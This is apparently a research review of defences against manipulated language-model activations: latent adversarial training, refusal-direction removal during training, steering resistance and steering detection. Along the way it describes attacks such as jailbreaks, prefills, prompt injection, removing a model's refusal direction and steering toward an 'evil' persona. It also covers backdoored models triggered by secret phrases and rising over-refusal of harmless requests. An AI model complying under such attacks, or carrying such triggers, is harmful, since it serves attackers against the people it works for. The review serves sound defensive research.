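Training for output consistency also worked against a learned trigger. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on harmful data under a system prompt that asks for the harmful behaviour, so that the behaviour does not spread to normal use. Restoring that prompt can bring the behaviour back. Gautam and colleagues trained three such models to answer with the prompt as they did without it. This reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, even when the prompt was paraphrased.

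Their results on jailbreaks are less encouraging. After output consistency training on jailbreaks, Gemma 3 27B's compliance rate went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76% to 11% in the same model. Differences in the training data or the adapters may explain this, but the benefit depends on details of the training. The same training did reduce sycophancy to 42% of its original level, although the training data contained no sycophantic prompts.

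Gautam and colleagues recommend internal targets when every disturbed token has a clean counterpart, and output targets when the failure develops over the course of the response. By that rule, internal targets suit a steering vector as long as the text is the same in both runs. Once steering changes the text, the tokens no longer correspond and only output targets are usable.

### A denoiser outside the model

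Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built a separate network that restores activations and left the language model unchanged. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, on one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of Llama models reading web text. Training mixes a clean activation z₀ with noise ε,

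zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + tε

for random values of t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction ε − z₀ that separates them. By following its predictions in small steps, it can turn pure noise into a new activation. The steps also help with the averaging problem. A single guess may fall between two natural regions, whereas a series of small corrections tends to end inside one of them.

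The procedure restores a steered activation by mixing it in equal parts with noise and then removing the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides fine details, which the network replaces with typical ones, while larger features remain. The procedure also slightly damages natural activations. On ordinary text, it raised the prediction loss of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

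Restoration made steered text more fluent at the same steering strength. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, a range in which steering alone often produces repetitive text. This held for 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder. The restorer for the 8B model has 3.4 billion parameters, so it adds considerable computation.

The restorer preserves the effect of steering, as Luo and colleagues intended. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards an "evil" persona. With restoration, they could raise the steering strength from 2 to 3 without losing fluency, and the persona was more pronounced at the same level of fluency. Restoration therefore improved coherence but also made it easier to override the model's values.

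This is because the restorer processes one token's activation at a time and has learned which activations are common, not which one the user's request should have produced. Web text contains plenty of cruelty, so an activation that represents cruelty can be typical.

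## Training against worst-case perturbations of activations

A model that has learned to ignore random noise in its activations can still fail when a change is chosen to do the most harm. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the most harmful direction, so it shifts the loss about 64 times less than a chosen change of the same length, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Repeated random tries would not find the harmful direction either, because each has less than a one in ten billion chance of having even a tenth of its length along that direction.

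The gap widens if the change covers several tokens. A change over 50 tokens, with one limit on its total length, has 204,800 components, and a random one typically has only about 1/450 of its length in the worst direction.

These figures hold for small perturbations. Gu and colleagues used noise with the same norm as the activation. Using a gradient to choose the noise's direction at most doubled the rate of unsafe answers in Qwen and Llama compared with random noise, presumably because noise that large does damage in almost any direction.

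### One round of training

Latent adversarial training searches for the worst small change and trains the model to behave well despite it. Call the layers up to the point of attack f and the later layers g. The problem has two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt, y for the wanted answer, δ for the change and ε for its greatest allowed length. In the untargeted version, shown here, the inner search makes the wanted answer as unlikely as it can. In the targeted version, it steers the model towards a particular bad answer.

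Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the targeted version to make models refuse harmful requests. One round works like this:

1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r.
2. Pick the layers to attack. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit ε. The attack changes only the activations of the request's tokens, not those of the answer.
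3. Search for the change that minimises

   − log p(r | x, δ) − log(1 − p(c | x, δ))

   by taking small steps down the gradient. Whenever δ grows longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. With ε = 2 and a δ of length 2.5, this means multiplying δ by 0.8.
4. Keep δ fixed and update the weights to reduce the same loss with the two answers swapped:

   − log p(c | x, δ) − log(1 − p(r | x, δ))

5. Also train on harmless requests with no perturbation, to preserve ordinary behaviour. The loss is either the usual one on good answers or the divergence from the original model's predictions, KL( p_original ‖ p_trained ).

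The next round needs a new search, because δ fits only this request and these weights. Without step 5, the model could do well by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL loss, which does not depend on how good the example answers are.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a similar recipe to train models not to leak information, with eight search steps, four layers spread from about 20% to 90% of the model's depth, and a KL term with half the weight of the other losses. It stops lowering the probability of a token in the leak once that probability is below about 0.7%. The perturbation's length is limited to ε = 2 in three models from different families, which probably makes the attack much stronger in some than in others. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, a perturbation of length 2 would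 be 6% of the length of a typical activation in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.3% in Gemma 2 2B.

### The case for attacking activations

The untargeted version came first, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to protect models from failures that their developers had not foreseen. Ordinary adversarial training works on inputs, so somebody first has to find inputs that cause the failure. The possible activations at a given layer include those produced by every input and many that no input produces, so searching among them may trigger a failure that no one has found a prompt for.

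The argument can be made exact. Suppose an unknown prompt x′ makes the model fail, its activations lie within ε of those of a known prompt x, and both prompts call for the same answer y. Then

L( g(f(x′)), y ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

and a model that does well against the worst change near x also does well on x′. But nobody knows beforehand whether ε is large enough to reach x′. The gradient search also finds a bad change and not necessarily the worst one, so a low loss in training does not guarantee a low loss on x′.

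Casper and colleagues tested the idea by planting trojans in models, hidden triggers that set off a chosen wrong response. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: worst-case changes to the activations, worst-case changes to the input, or random changes to the activations that matched the worst-case ones in length. For text, they perturbed the embeddings as the input, because a gradient cannot adjust words directly. They varied the perturbation size and compared the best trade-offs each kind achieved between ordinary performance and robustness.

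The gains were clearest in image classification, where latent training gave the best trade-offs throughout. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than input training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch, but by only 1.5% more for trojans triggered by natural features of an image. In a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%, and at some points on the curve the other two methods did as well or better.

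The researchers taught Llama 2 7B Chat eight trojans, each a keyword followed by nonsense, along with desirable and undesirable text from one of two datasets. Latent training then removed the trojans better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on the other, even though the trojans were the same. In some settings, all three methods made the trojans stronger. Trojans are the kind of unforeseen failure the method was meant for, so these results count against the general argument for it. Evidently, the worst change near an ordinary prompt doesn't have to resemble the change a trigger causes.

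These experiments also provide little evidence about recovery from perturbed activations. Casper and colleagues write that they used the perturbations only to prepare models for unusual inputs, not to make models resist the perturbations themselves.

### Aiming at a known failure

Targeted training is less general, because the developer has to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, though not what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on jailbreaks, backdoors (also called trojans) and unwanted knowledge.

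For jailbreaks, they combined attacks on the embeddings with attacks on deeper layers and compared the result with refusal training alone. These are the figures for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With both adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks: prefilled harmful opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Successful attacks: another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
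| Successful attacks: text added by an optimiser | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Successful attacks: many bad examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Helps with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

In the first row, training perturbed only the request's activations and never included a prefill, yet prefills succeeded half as often as they did after refusal training. Robustness to perturbed activations can therefore carry over to unsafe text.

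The contribution of the deeper layers is harder to measure because the last column adds two attacks at once. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 against embedding attacks alone, which cut the success rate of prefills from 27.7% to 4.3% and left little room for improvement. Training Llama 3 against untargeted attacks worked about as well as training it against targeted ones for some jailbreaks, and much worse for others. The researchers could still jailbreak the final Llama 3 model by hand, by asking an innocent question about history before the harmful one.

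The backdoor results are stronger. Another group had trained five models to answer harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared. Without using the phrases, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without latent attacks that pushed towards the harmful ones. A reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. With the phrase present, one model scored −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after latent adversarial training. The corresponding scores for two other models were −7.0, −1.3 and 2.8, and −10.1, −4.3 and 2.5. Without the phrase, scores rose by broadly similar amounts whether or not training included latent attacks.

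Casper and colleagues' trojans had produced nonsense unrelated to anything in the later training, whereas these backdoors produced harmful text, which the attacks also aimed to produce. This difference could explain why the targeted method succeeded and the untargeted one had been unreliable. If so, the targeted method protects much better against unforeseen triggers for a foreseen behaviour than against unforeseen behaviour.

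For unlearning, the inner search looks for perturbations that bring back the knowledge training is removing. Adding latent attacks to one existing unlearning method lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the knowledge was still easy to restore. Retraining up to 20 times on the same two examples closed an average of 59.9% of the gap to the original model, compared with 74.7% without latent attacks.

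Nearly all of this work defines good behaviour as refusing or withholding something. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) instead applies the targeted method to a personality questionnaire. The inner search pushes the model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. This comes closer to training a model's values in general, but a model that describes its character consistently may still act in ways that don't match the description.

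### Tests against new attacks

One way to test latent adversarial training is to tamper with the trained model's activations. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, did this with three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one trained against attacks on its embeddings, and one trained against untargeted attacks at layer 4. They computed each model's refusal direction from its own activations, removed that direction at every layer and token, and gave the model 520 harmful requests.

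The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of them, the original model 20.4% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, but there is no sign that latent training helped here. It did help when the researchers removed the original model's refusal direction instead of the trained model's own.

The reason may be that training concentrated the model's representation of refusal in fewer directions, so that removing one takes away more of what the model relies on. In the latent-trained model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how harmful and harmless prompts differed, compared with 54% in the original. The latent-trained model's refusal direction was also the most damaging one to remove from the other two models.

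This is a harsh test because the training used bounded changes at one early layer, whereas the attack removed a whole component everywhere. Abbas and colleagues also studied only a single model from 2023. Still, the result shows that training against small worst-case changes at one layer can leave a model vulnerable to a different edit of the same activations.

Results are better for attacks through text, at least for classifiers. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three models to judge film reviews and let an optimiser add misleading text to the end of each review. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. After latent adversarial training, it succeeded 2% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, 10% with Qwen 2.5 3B and 14% with Pythia 1.4B. After embedding training, the rates were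 8%, 35% and 19%, respectively. However, latent training had an advantage in this comparison because it updated all the weights, while embedding training updated less than 1% of them.

It has long been uncertain whether training on perturbed embeddings can substitute for training on real text. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT, an older and smaller model, on film reviews, then attacked it by swapping words. On the longer reviews, the attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time without a defence, and 66.2% and 71.4% of the time after two kinds of embedding training. Training on real word swaps lowered the rate to between 49% and 60%. Embedding training did slightly improve accuracy on reviews from another website. The embedding perturbations were tiny (length at most 0.003), so larger ones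 might have protected the model better.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected text, in one of three positions, and optimised them for five or ten steps. All six versions protected the model less well than training on fixed injected text. Injections succeeded 2.2 to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text and 98.1% with no defence.

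That test used standard injections, much like those in the simpler training, so it could have missed a benefit against unfamiliar attacks. Chen and colleagues did get strong protection by searching for the worst injections. For each training example, they tried up to 240 and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without one. An adaptive attack with 800 attempts per task succeeded against Qwen3.6 27B on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for an earlier defence trained on fixed injections.

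*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which combines the two approaches by adding some text attacks to embedding training. It takes about as long to run as embedding training alone. The text attacks keep part of the training on states that can occur with real input, while the embedding attacks provide many more examples than a search through text could find with the same compute.

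### Distance and meaning

Many of the states that the inner search finds may never arise in use. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states almost never exactly match a state produced by any prompt. Their theorem doesn't rule out near matches, but the inner search can change thousands of numbers, and nothing in the search keeps them near natural activations. Casper and colleagues tried to limit this by clipping each number to the range seen in the current batch, but numbers that are each within the normal range can still form an unnatural combination, as in Finlayson and colleagues' artificial activations. Training on such states wastes some of the model's capacity if prompts are the only concern, but these states are the relevant ones for defending against tampering.

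Bounding the size of the perturbation causes a more basic problem, because a small change in activations can be a large change in meaning. Suppose the search alters the activations of a request for help with violence until the later layers represent it as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Helping is the right response to that question, but the training target is still a refusal, so the model learns to refuse when its activations represent a harmless question. A tighter bound avoids this but excludes larger changes that preserve the meaning, such as those from a thorough rewording.

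*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) restricts the perturbation's direction as well as its size, building its attack from the 30% of activation dimensions most relevant to refusal. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, replaced the bound on distance. They wanted models to answer equally well however a user words a question. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the wording that produced the worst answer tended to lie further from the original question in activation space, though the correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was only 0.36.

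Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, searches for the longest change that hardly affects the loss on a good answer:

max ‖δ‖ subject to | J_δ − J₀ | ≤ ε

where J₀ is the ordinary loss, J_δ is the loss with the change in place, and ε now limits the difference between them. The idea is that a paraphrase should leave a good answer about as likely as before. The search enforces the limit with a penalty that grows while the change violates it and shrinks otherwise. The model then trains on the good answer with δ in place, and also on ordinary examples.

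Latent adversarial training fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage, whereas this method fixes the damage and looks for the greatest size. By design, then, its perturbations leave the model little to correct, and the improvements were small. Fu and Barez tested each question in its original form and in ten paraphrases, and measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's:

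| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Latent adversarial training | Latent adversarial paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, average wording | 15.4% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, worst wording | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, average wording | 12.6% | 12.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistral 7B, worst wording | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, average wording | 13.2% | 13.8% | 14.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, worst wording | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

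In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, the same method scored 5.0% on the worst wording instead of 2.0%, so variation between runs or settings may be larger than most of these gains. Removing the limit on the loss in that experiment lowered the score from 5.0% to 1.6%, which supports using the limit. But a stable loss is only a rough sign of stable meaning, because two different questions can make the same answer equally likely, particularly if the answer is vague.

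### Costs in ability, helpfulness and computing

The loss of ability ranges from slight to severe. Targeted training lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU score by 2.5 points, while refusal training alone did not lower it. In Fu and Barez's experiments, ordinary latent adversarial training lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a set of easy science questions from 80.3% to 62.8%, but lowered Mistral 7B's by only 1.4 points. In one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups, increasing the search steps from five to ten cut the success rate of injections from 3.3% to 2.2% but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

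Such swings fit Sheshadri and colleagues' warning that results depend heavily on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training needs ordinary examples to stay stable. When Fu and Barez left out the ordinary examples, their model's average win rate fell from 17.9% to 11.4%. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports that adding a penalty on the embeddings improved the balance between helpfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The weight of the penalty hardly mattered, possibly because the optimiser rescales the gradients.

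Over-refusal was milder than the Python example might suggest. Llama 2 7B Chat originally helped with 97.6% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, compared with 93.6% after refusal training and 96.2% after the full adversarial method. The difference between the two trained models is within the margin of error. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they would have missed evasive answers.

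The inner search accounts for most of the computing. He and colleagues estimate that eight search steps take about two-thirds of the total. Sheshadri and colleagues' full method needed nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training. In their main comparison, searching for adversarial text during training needed over 700 times as many passes as the full method.

He and colleagues reduced computation further by running the search on a copy of the model with some neurons removed. They also trained only a small correction to the activations, which worked poorly in late layers, where the disturbance had already spread. Together, the two changes reduced computation by about 30%. In Pythia, removing a quarter of the neurons from the copy raised the success rate of optimised attacks on the defended model from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, close to the 97% for an undefended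 model. Training still used perturbations, but the search no longer found ones that harmed the full model.

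## Training while chosen directions are added or removed

Latent adversarial training looks for the small change to a model's activations that does the most damage, regardless of what the change means. Other researchers start from a direction with a known meaning, such as refusal or a particular wrong answer. They add or remove it during training and choose how the model should behave in that state. These experiments test most directly whether a model can learn to cope with disturbed activations, and their results depend heavily on what the training rewards.

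### Refusing without the refusal direction

A chat model's refusals often depend on a single direction, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Anyone with the weights can remove this direction at every layer, after which many models answer most harmful requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse even without it. Their method, DeepRefusal, works as follows:

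1. Compute a candidate direction at every layer, for each token position between the request and the answer. Keep the one that works best in both directions, so that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. This direction, r, stays fixed.
2. During fine-tuning, remove r at random places:

   h′ = h − Q M (h · r)r

Here r has length 1. Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token in that layer, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
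3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with these removals applied. Some of the refusals follow the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.
4. Mix in ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful, to limit the loss of helpfulness.

The best value of p was 0.5, so a given token lost the direction at a given layer a quarter of the time. If one layer writes a refusal signal along r, the chance that it survives the next eight layers is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, even counting only removals from the residual stream. To refuse reliably, the model therefore has to keep rewriting the signal at later layers or represent refusal in other directions too.

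Because the method combines two kinds of practice, Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tested each one alone. These are the shares of successful attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Training | Refusal direction removed | Unsafe opening prefilled | Request disguised as code | Text added by an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary refusals | 83.5% | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
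| Refusals after unsafe openings | 77.7% | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Refusals with the direction removed | 0.0% | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Training with unsafe text hardly protected the model against altered activations, and training with altered activations gave no protection against unsafe openings. This is the clearest evidence so far that learning to recover from one kind of disturbance doesn't necessarily help with the other. Removing the refusal direction during training did protect the model against one kind of text attack, requests disguised as code, which it had never seen. Perhaps such requests fail to activate the refusal direction, as the training imitates, whereas a prefill mainly makes a harmful continuation likely. *Fail-Closed Alignment*, however, found some protection against prefills after training with refusal directions removed, so the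 result may depend on the model or the details of the method.

The defence worked even though the attack in the first column of figures recomputes the refusal direction from the trained model instead of using an outdated one. The defence was weaker in some other models. Removing the direction still worked on 36.9% of requests in Llama 2 7B, down from 90.4%, and requests disguised as code succeeded 73.5% of the time in Mistral 7B.

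The removals had to be frequent. Removing the refusal direction from the trained Llama 3 still succeeded 73.5% of the time with p = 0.3, compared with 3.3% with p = 0.5. The paper also gives 0.2% for p = 0.5, so differences of a few points mean little. At p = 0.3, a signal along r has a 47% chance of surviving eight layers, so the model could probably still rely on it.

More frequent removal also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It refused 20.0% of them with p = 0, 28.5% with p = 0.5 and 49.5% with p = 1. At p = 1 the model never trains with the direction present. When the direction returns at test time, it presumably adds to whatever else the model has learned to use for refusing.

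General abilities held up better. After training, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 63.6% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 72.4% on GSM8K. Its score for conversation quality on MT-Bench fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Training on the same data without removing the direction caused a drop about two-thirds as large.

### How far the protection reaches

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of removing the refusal direction during training. They had found that four very different text attacks all moved a model's activations away from refusal along this direction. When they restored the direction to its usual value during successful attacks, most of the attacks stopped working. Removing the direction therefore imitates many text attacks at once and needs no search. Their training took 1.5 forward passes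 per step, compared with 11 for latent adversarial training.

In Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues cut the success rate of direction removal from 53.3% to 10.4%. Ordinary refusal training left it at 50.8% and latent adversarial training at 45.0%. The latter result agrees with Abbas and colleagues' finding that training on small worst-case changes prepares a model poorly for this attack. Yu and colleagues' training lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.7 points and did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Some optimised prompts still worked, especially when they led the model to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the direction from ordinary English requests.

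The two groups disagree about whether to recompute the direction during training. Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps because training changes how the model represents refusal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found the recomputed directions unstable, and removing the direction still succeeded 75.8% of the time against their own version with recomputation. The methods differ in other ways, including which tokens lose the direction, so it is unclear why recomputing worked for only one group.

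It may be possible to get some of this protection without touching activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked the weakness of its refusals to their repetitive openings. If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with the same few words, the updates for those words push the activations in nearly the same direction. Labunets measured how spread out the changes were by their stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … is

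(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank equals 1 if all the changes lie along one direction and 4 if they are spread equally over four. Training on refusals with varied openings could raise it and make refusal harder to remove. The evidence comes from one small model and some controlled fine-tuning, but varying the openings takes little effort.

An attacker can also vary the attack. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews a related defence that trains a model against the removal of refusal at the model's most vulnerable layer, and reports that variants of the attack still succeeded 49 to 68% of the time. Someone who has the weights can instead fine-tune the model to stop refusing, a threat that Xie, Zhang and colleagues leave out of their study.

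### Giving the clean answer under live steering

DeepRefusal removes one direction, whereas most steering adds one, and there is no way to know in advance which one. In July 2026, JacoDuToit, who publishes models on the sharing site Hugging Face, trained *full_7b*, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give the same answers under many different steering vectors as it gives without steering. The vectors were applied at layer 14 of 28 in about 70% of the training examples, at strengths of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. In August, JacoDuToit used the same method to train *full_3b* from the 3-billion-parameter version, steering at layer 18.

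The table shows how often each model answered factual questions correctly while vectors for concepts absent from its training pushed it towards wrong answers.

| Steering strength | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 88% | 98% | 84% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 85% | 14% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 74% | 1% | 44% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 26% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 4% |

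These large gains carry over to new concepts, though not completely. For vectors the models had trained on, accuracy at strength 1.0 was 96% in the larger model and 63% in the smaller one. Part of what they learned must therefore be specific to those vectors.

Resistance also weakened quickly when the vectors were stronger than any used in training. At strength 1.6, training raised the 7B model's correct answers by 20 points but only reduced its steered answers from 66% to 62%. Most of the gain came from a drop in answers that were neither correct nor steered, from 34% to 18%. In the 3B model, steered answers rose slightly, from 52% to 54%.

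A model could score well by learning to avoid whatever concept is injected. The model cards, the descriptions published with the models, include a control that, judging by its label, injects the concept of the correct answer, so a model that simply avoided the injected concept would answer wrongly. Depending on the injection strength, the trained 7B model still answered 71 to 100% of seven such questions correctly, and the 3B model 89 to 100% of nine. These are very few questions, but the results are evidence against simple avoidance.

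Both models answered all 17 questions correctly without steering, before and after training. With so few questions, a model could do this while losing a good deal of other knowledge or skill. The cards include no general benchmark results and no information on whether the 17 questions also appeared in training. The 680 steered tests of the 7B model at each strength reuse these questions with different vectors, so they provide much less evidence about new questions than 680 separate questions would.

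All of this evidence comes from one person's model cards, with a single random seed for each model. It also covers only factual questions, not values. The model has already learned the answer to a factual question and gives it a high probability, so training has a clear answer to preserve. Nobody has shown that the same training would keep a model honest, or make it refuse harmful requests, while someone steers it toward the opposite behaviour.

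### Learning to report a steering vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also trained models with steering vectors switched on, but rewarded them for reporting the vector. They used 500 concepts and seven models, and added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In half of the detection examples, the model had to say that it detected an injected thought and name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The remaining examples contained either random noise or no disturbance, and the model had to report that nothing had been injected. They also included an equal number of ordinary instructions, without steering, to preserve the models' general abilities.

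After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections on 121 new concepts and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. Llama 3 8B had the lowest detection rate, at 43.3%. Before training, none of the models detected more than 8.1% of injections.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected detection to be easy to learn. If natural activations follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible detector is

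α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

This is α/σ for a vector of length 1 along a direction that varies independently of the others with standard deviation σ. With σ = 2, strengths of 1 and 4 give ratios of 0.5 and 2. Detection should therefore rise sharply with strength, and in Gemma 2 9B it went from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 94% at a strength of 2. An ideal denoiser also removes a vector most easily where natural activations vary little, so the information a model needs to detect a vector could in principle help to cancel it.

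The models recognised vectors computed in other ways only if these pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, so they had not learned to detect perturbations in general. Gemma detected 91% of vectors from a logistic regression, whose cosine similarity to the training kind was 0.86, but only 1% of those from a principal component analysis, whose similarity was 0.29. JacoDuToit's adapters were also trained on vectors from average differences and may have the same limitation, since their cards report no tests with other kinds.

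Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five gave the targeted answer more often after training. The smallest increase was in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 24.2% to 28.6%, and the largest was in Gemma 2 9B, from 14.1% to 39.6%. Some of the increase arose because the original models became incoherent at high steering strengths and so gave the targeted answer less often.

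Detection training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% even without steering, so incoherence can't explain the results on these requests. With the strongest steering towards compliance, the original model complied 19% of the time and the trained model 55%. Steering therefore added 18 points in the original model and 32 in the trained one, so training seems to have both weakened the model's refusals and made them easier to overcome with steering.

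Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two reasons. The first is that reporting a vector and answering a question use different pathways. In Gemma, the later layers gradually rotated the effects of different vectors towards one shared direction, which made the words of a detection report more likely. When the researchers added the rotated signal directly at the last layer, the average probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 under ordinary steering. Adding the unrotated vector there gave 0.326. The rotated signal is therefore enough to produce the report, but nothing in the training makes the model use it to cancel the vector's effect on other answers.

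Their second reason is that fine-tuning itself damages the model. The adapter changes the layers after the injection, which also hold factual knowledge and support refusals. The 23% compliance without steering fits this explanation, and so do their results with the adapter at partial strength. At 90% strength, Gemma still detected every injection, and its GSM8K accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 13.0% at full strength. At 70%, accuracy rose to 66.5%, but detection fell to 77%. Both reasons could be correct, and a comparison adapter trained only on the ordinary instructions would help show how much each contributes.

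### Why the two targets give opposite results

A simplified calculation shows why training on the same kind of disturbance can help in one case and not in the other. Let m be the lead in score that the right answer has over the wrong one without steering, and let s be the amount by which a vector at strength 1 shifts the scores towards the wrong answer. If the effect grows in proportion to the strength, the wrong answer wins when

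α s > m

With m = 6 and s = 8, this happens at any strength above 0.75. Training for the clean answer rewards the model for lowering s or raising m. If it lowers s to 5, the model withstands strengths up to 1.2, but not 1.6. JacoDuToit's models likewise improved most at moderate strengths.

Training for detection instead rewards a strong effect of the vector on the words of the report. This effect can grow to any size while s stays the same. Training for detection may even raise s, because a model that has to name the injected concept must carry information about it through to the last layer, where that information can influence any answer. If the model cancelled the vector completely as soon as it was injected, it would have no information about the concept to report.

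JacoDuToit's training data also differ in that the models practised ordinary tasks while steered. In the detection experiment, steering was active only when the prompt asked about injected thoughts, and the ordinary instructions were never steered. The models that McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic self-corrections did not practise ordinary tasks while steered either.

The experiments also differ in strengths, questions and adapter size, so they are not a controlled comparison of targets. Qwen 2.5 7B, which appears in both, became slightly easier to steer after learning to report vectors but much harder to steer after learning to answer despite them. A proper test would train copies of one model on the same vectors and questions and change only the target.

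It is not yet clear whether one model can both detect an added vector and resist its influence. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection and resistance may compete for the same capacity. *aware-resistant-v1* combines the two targets, but its model card gives no results. Naming the concept before answering might itself influence the answer, because the concept remains in the text even if later layers have cancelled the vector.

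### Vectors that are present only during training

Two other methods disturb activations during training for a different reason, which is to control what the model learns from flawed data. Their developers switch the disturbance off afterwards and do not expect anyone to steer the finished model.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. When a model has to be fine-tuned on data that may teach it a bad trait, the developer adds a vector that points towards that trait during training and removes it afterwards. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce malicious answers, such as advice on manipulating people. A judge model scored how "evil" its new answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 when an "evil" vector was added at layer 20 during fine-tuning.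 A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

Pushing a model towards a trait during training can stop it from learning the trait. Suppose a value of 3 along the trait direction would best fit the training data, and the model's own value is 1. Ordinary training raises that value towards 3. If a vector adds 4, the total is 5, which is too high, so training lowers the model's own value towards −1 to bring the total back to 3. When the developer removes the vector, the model is further from the trait than it was at the start.

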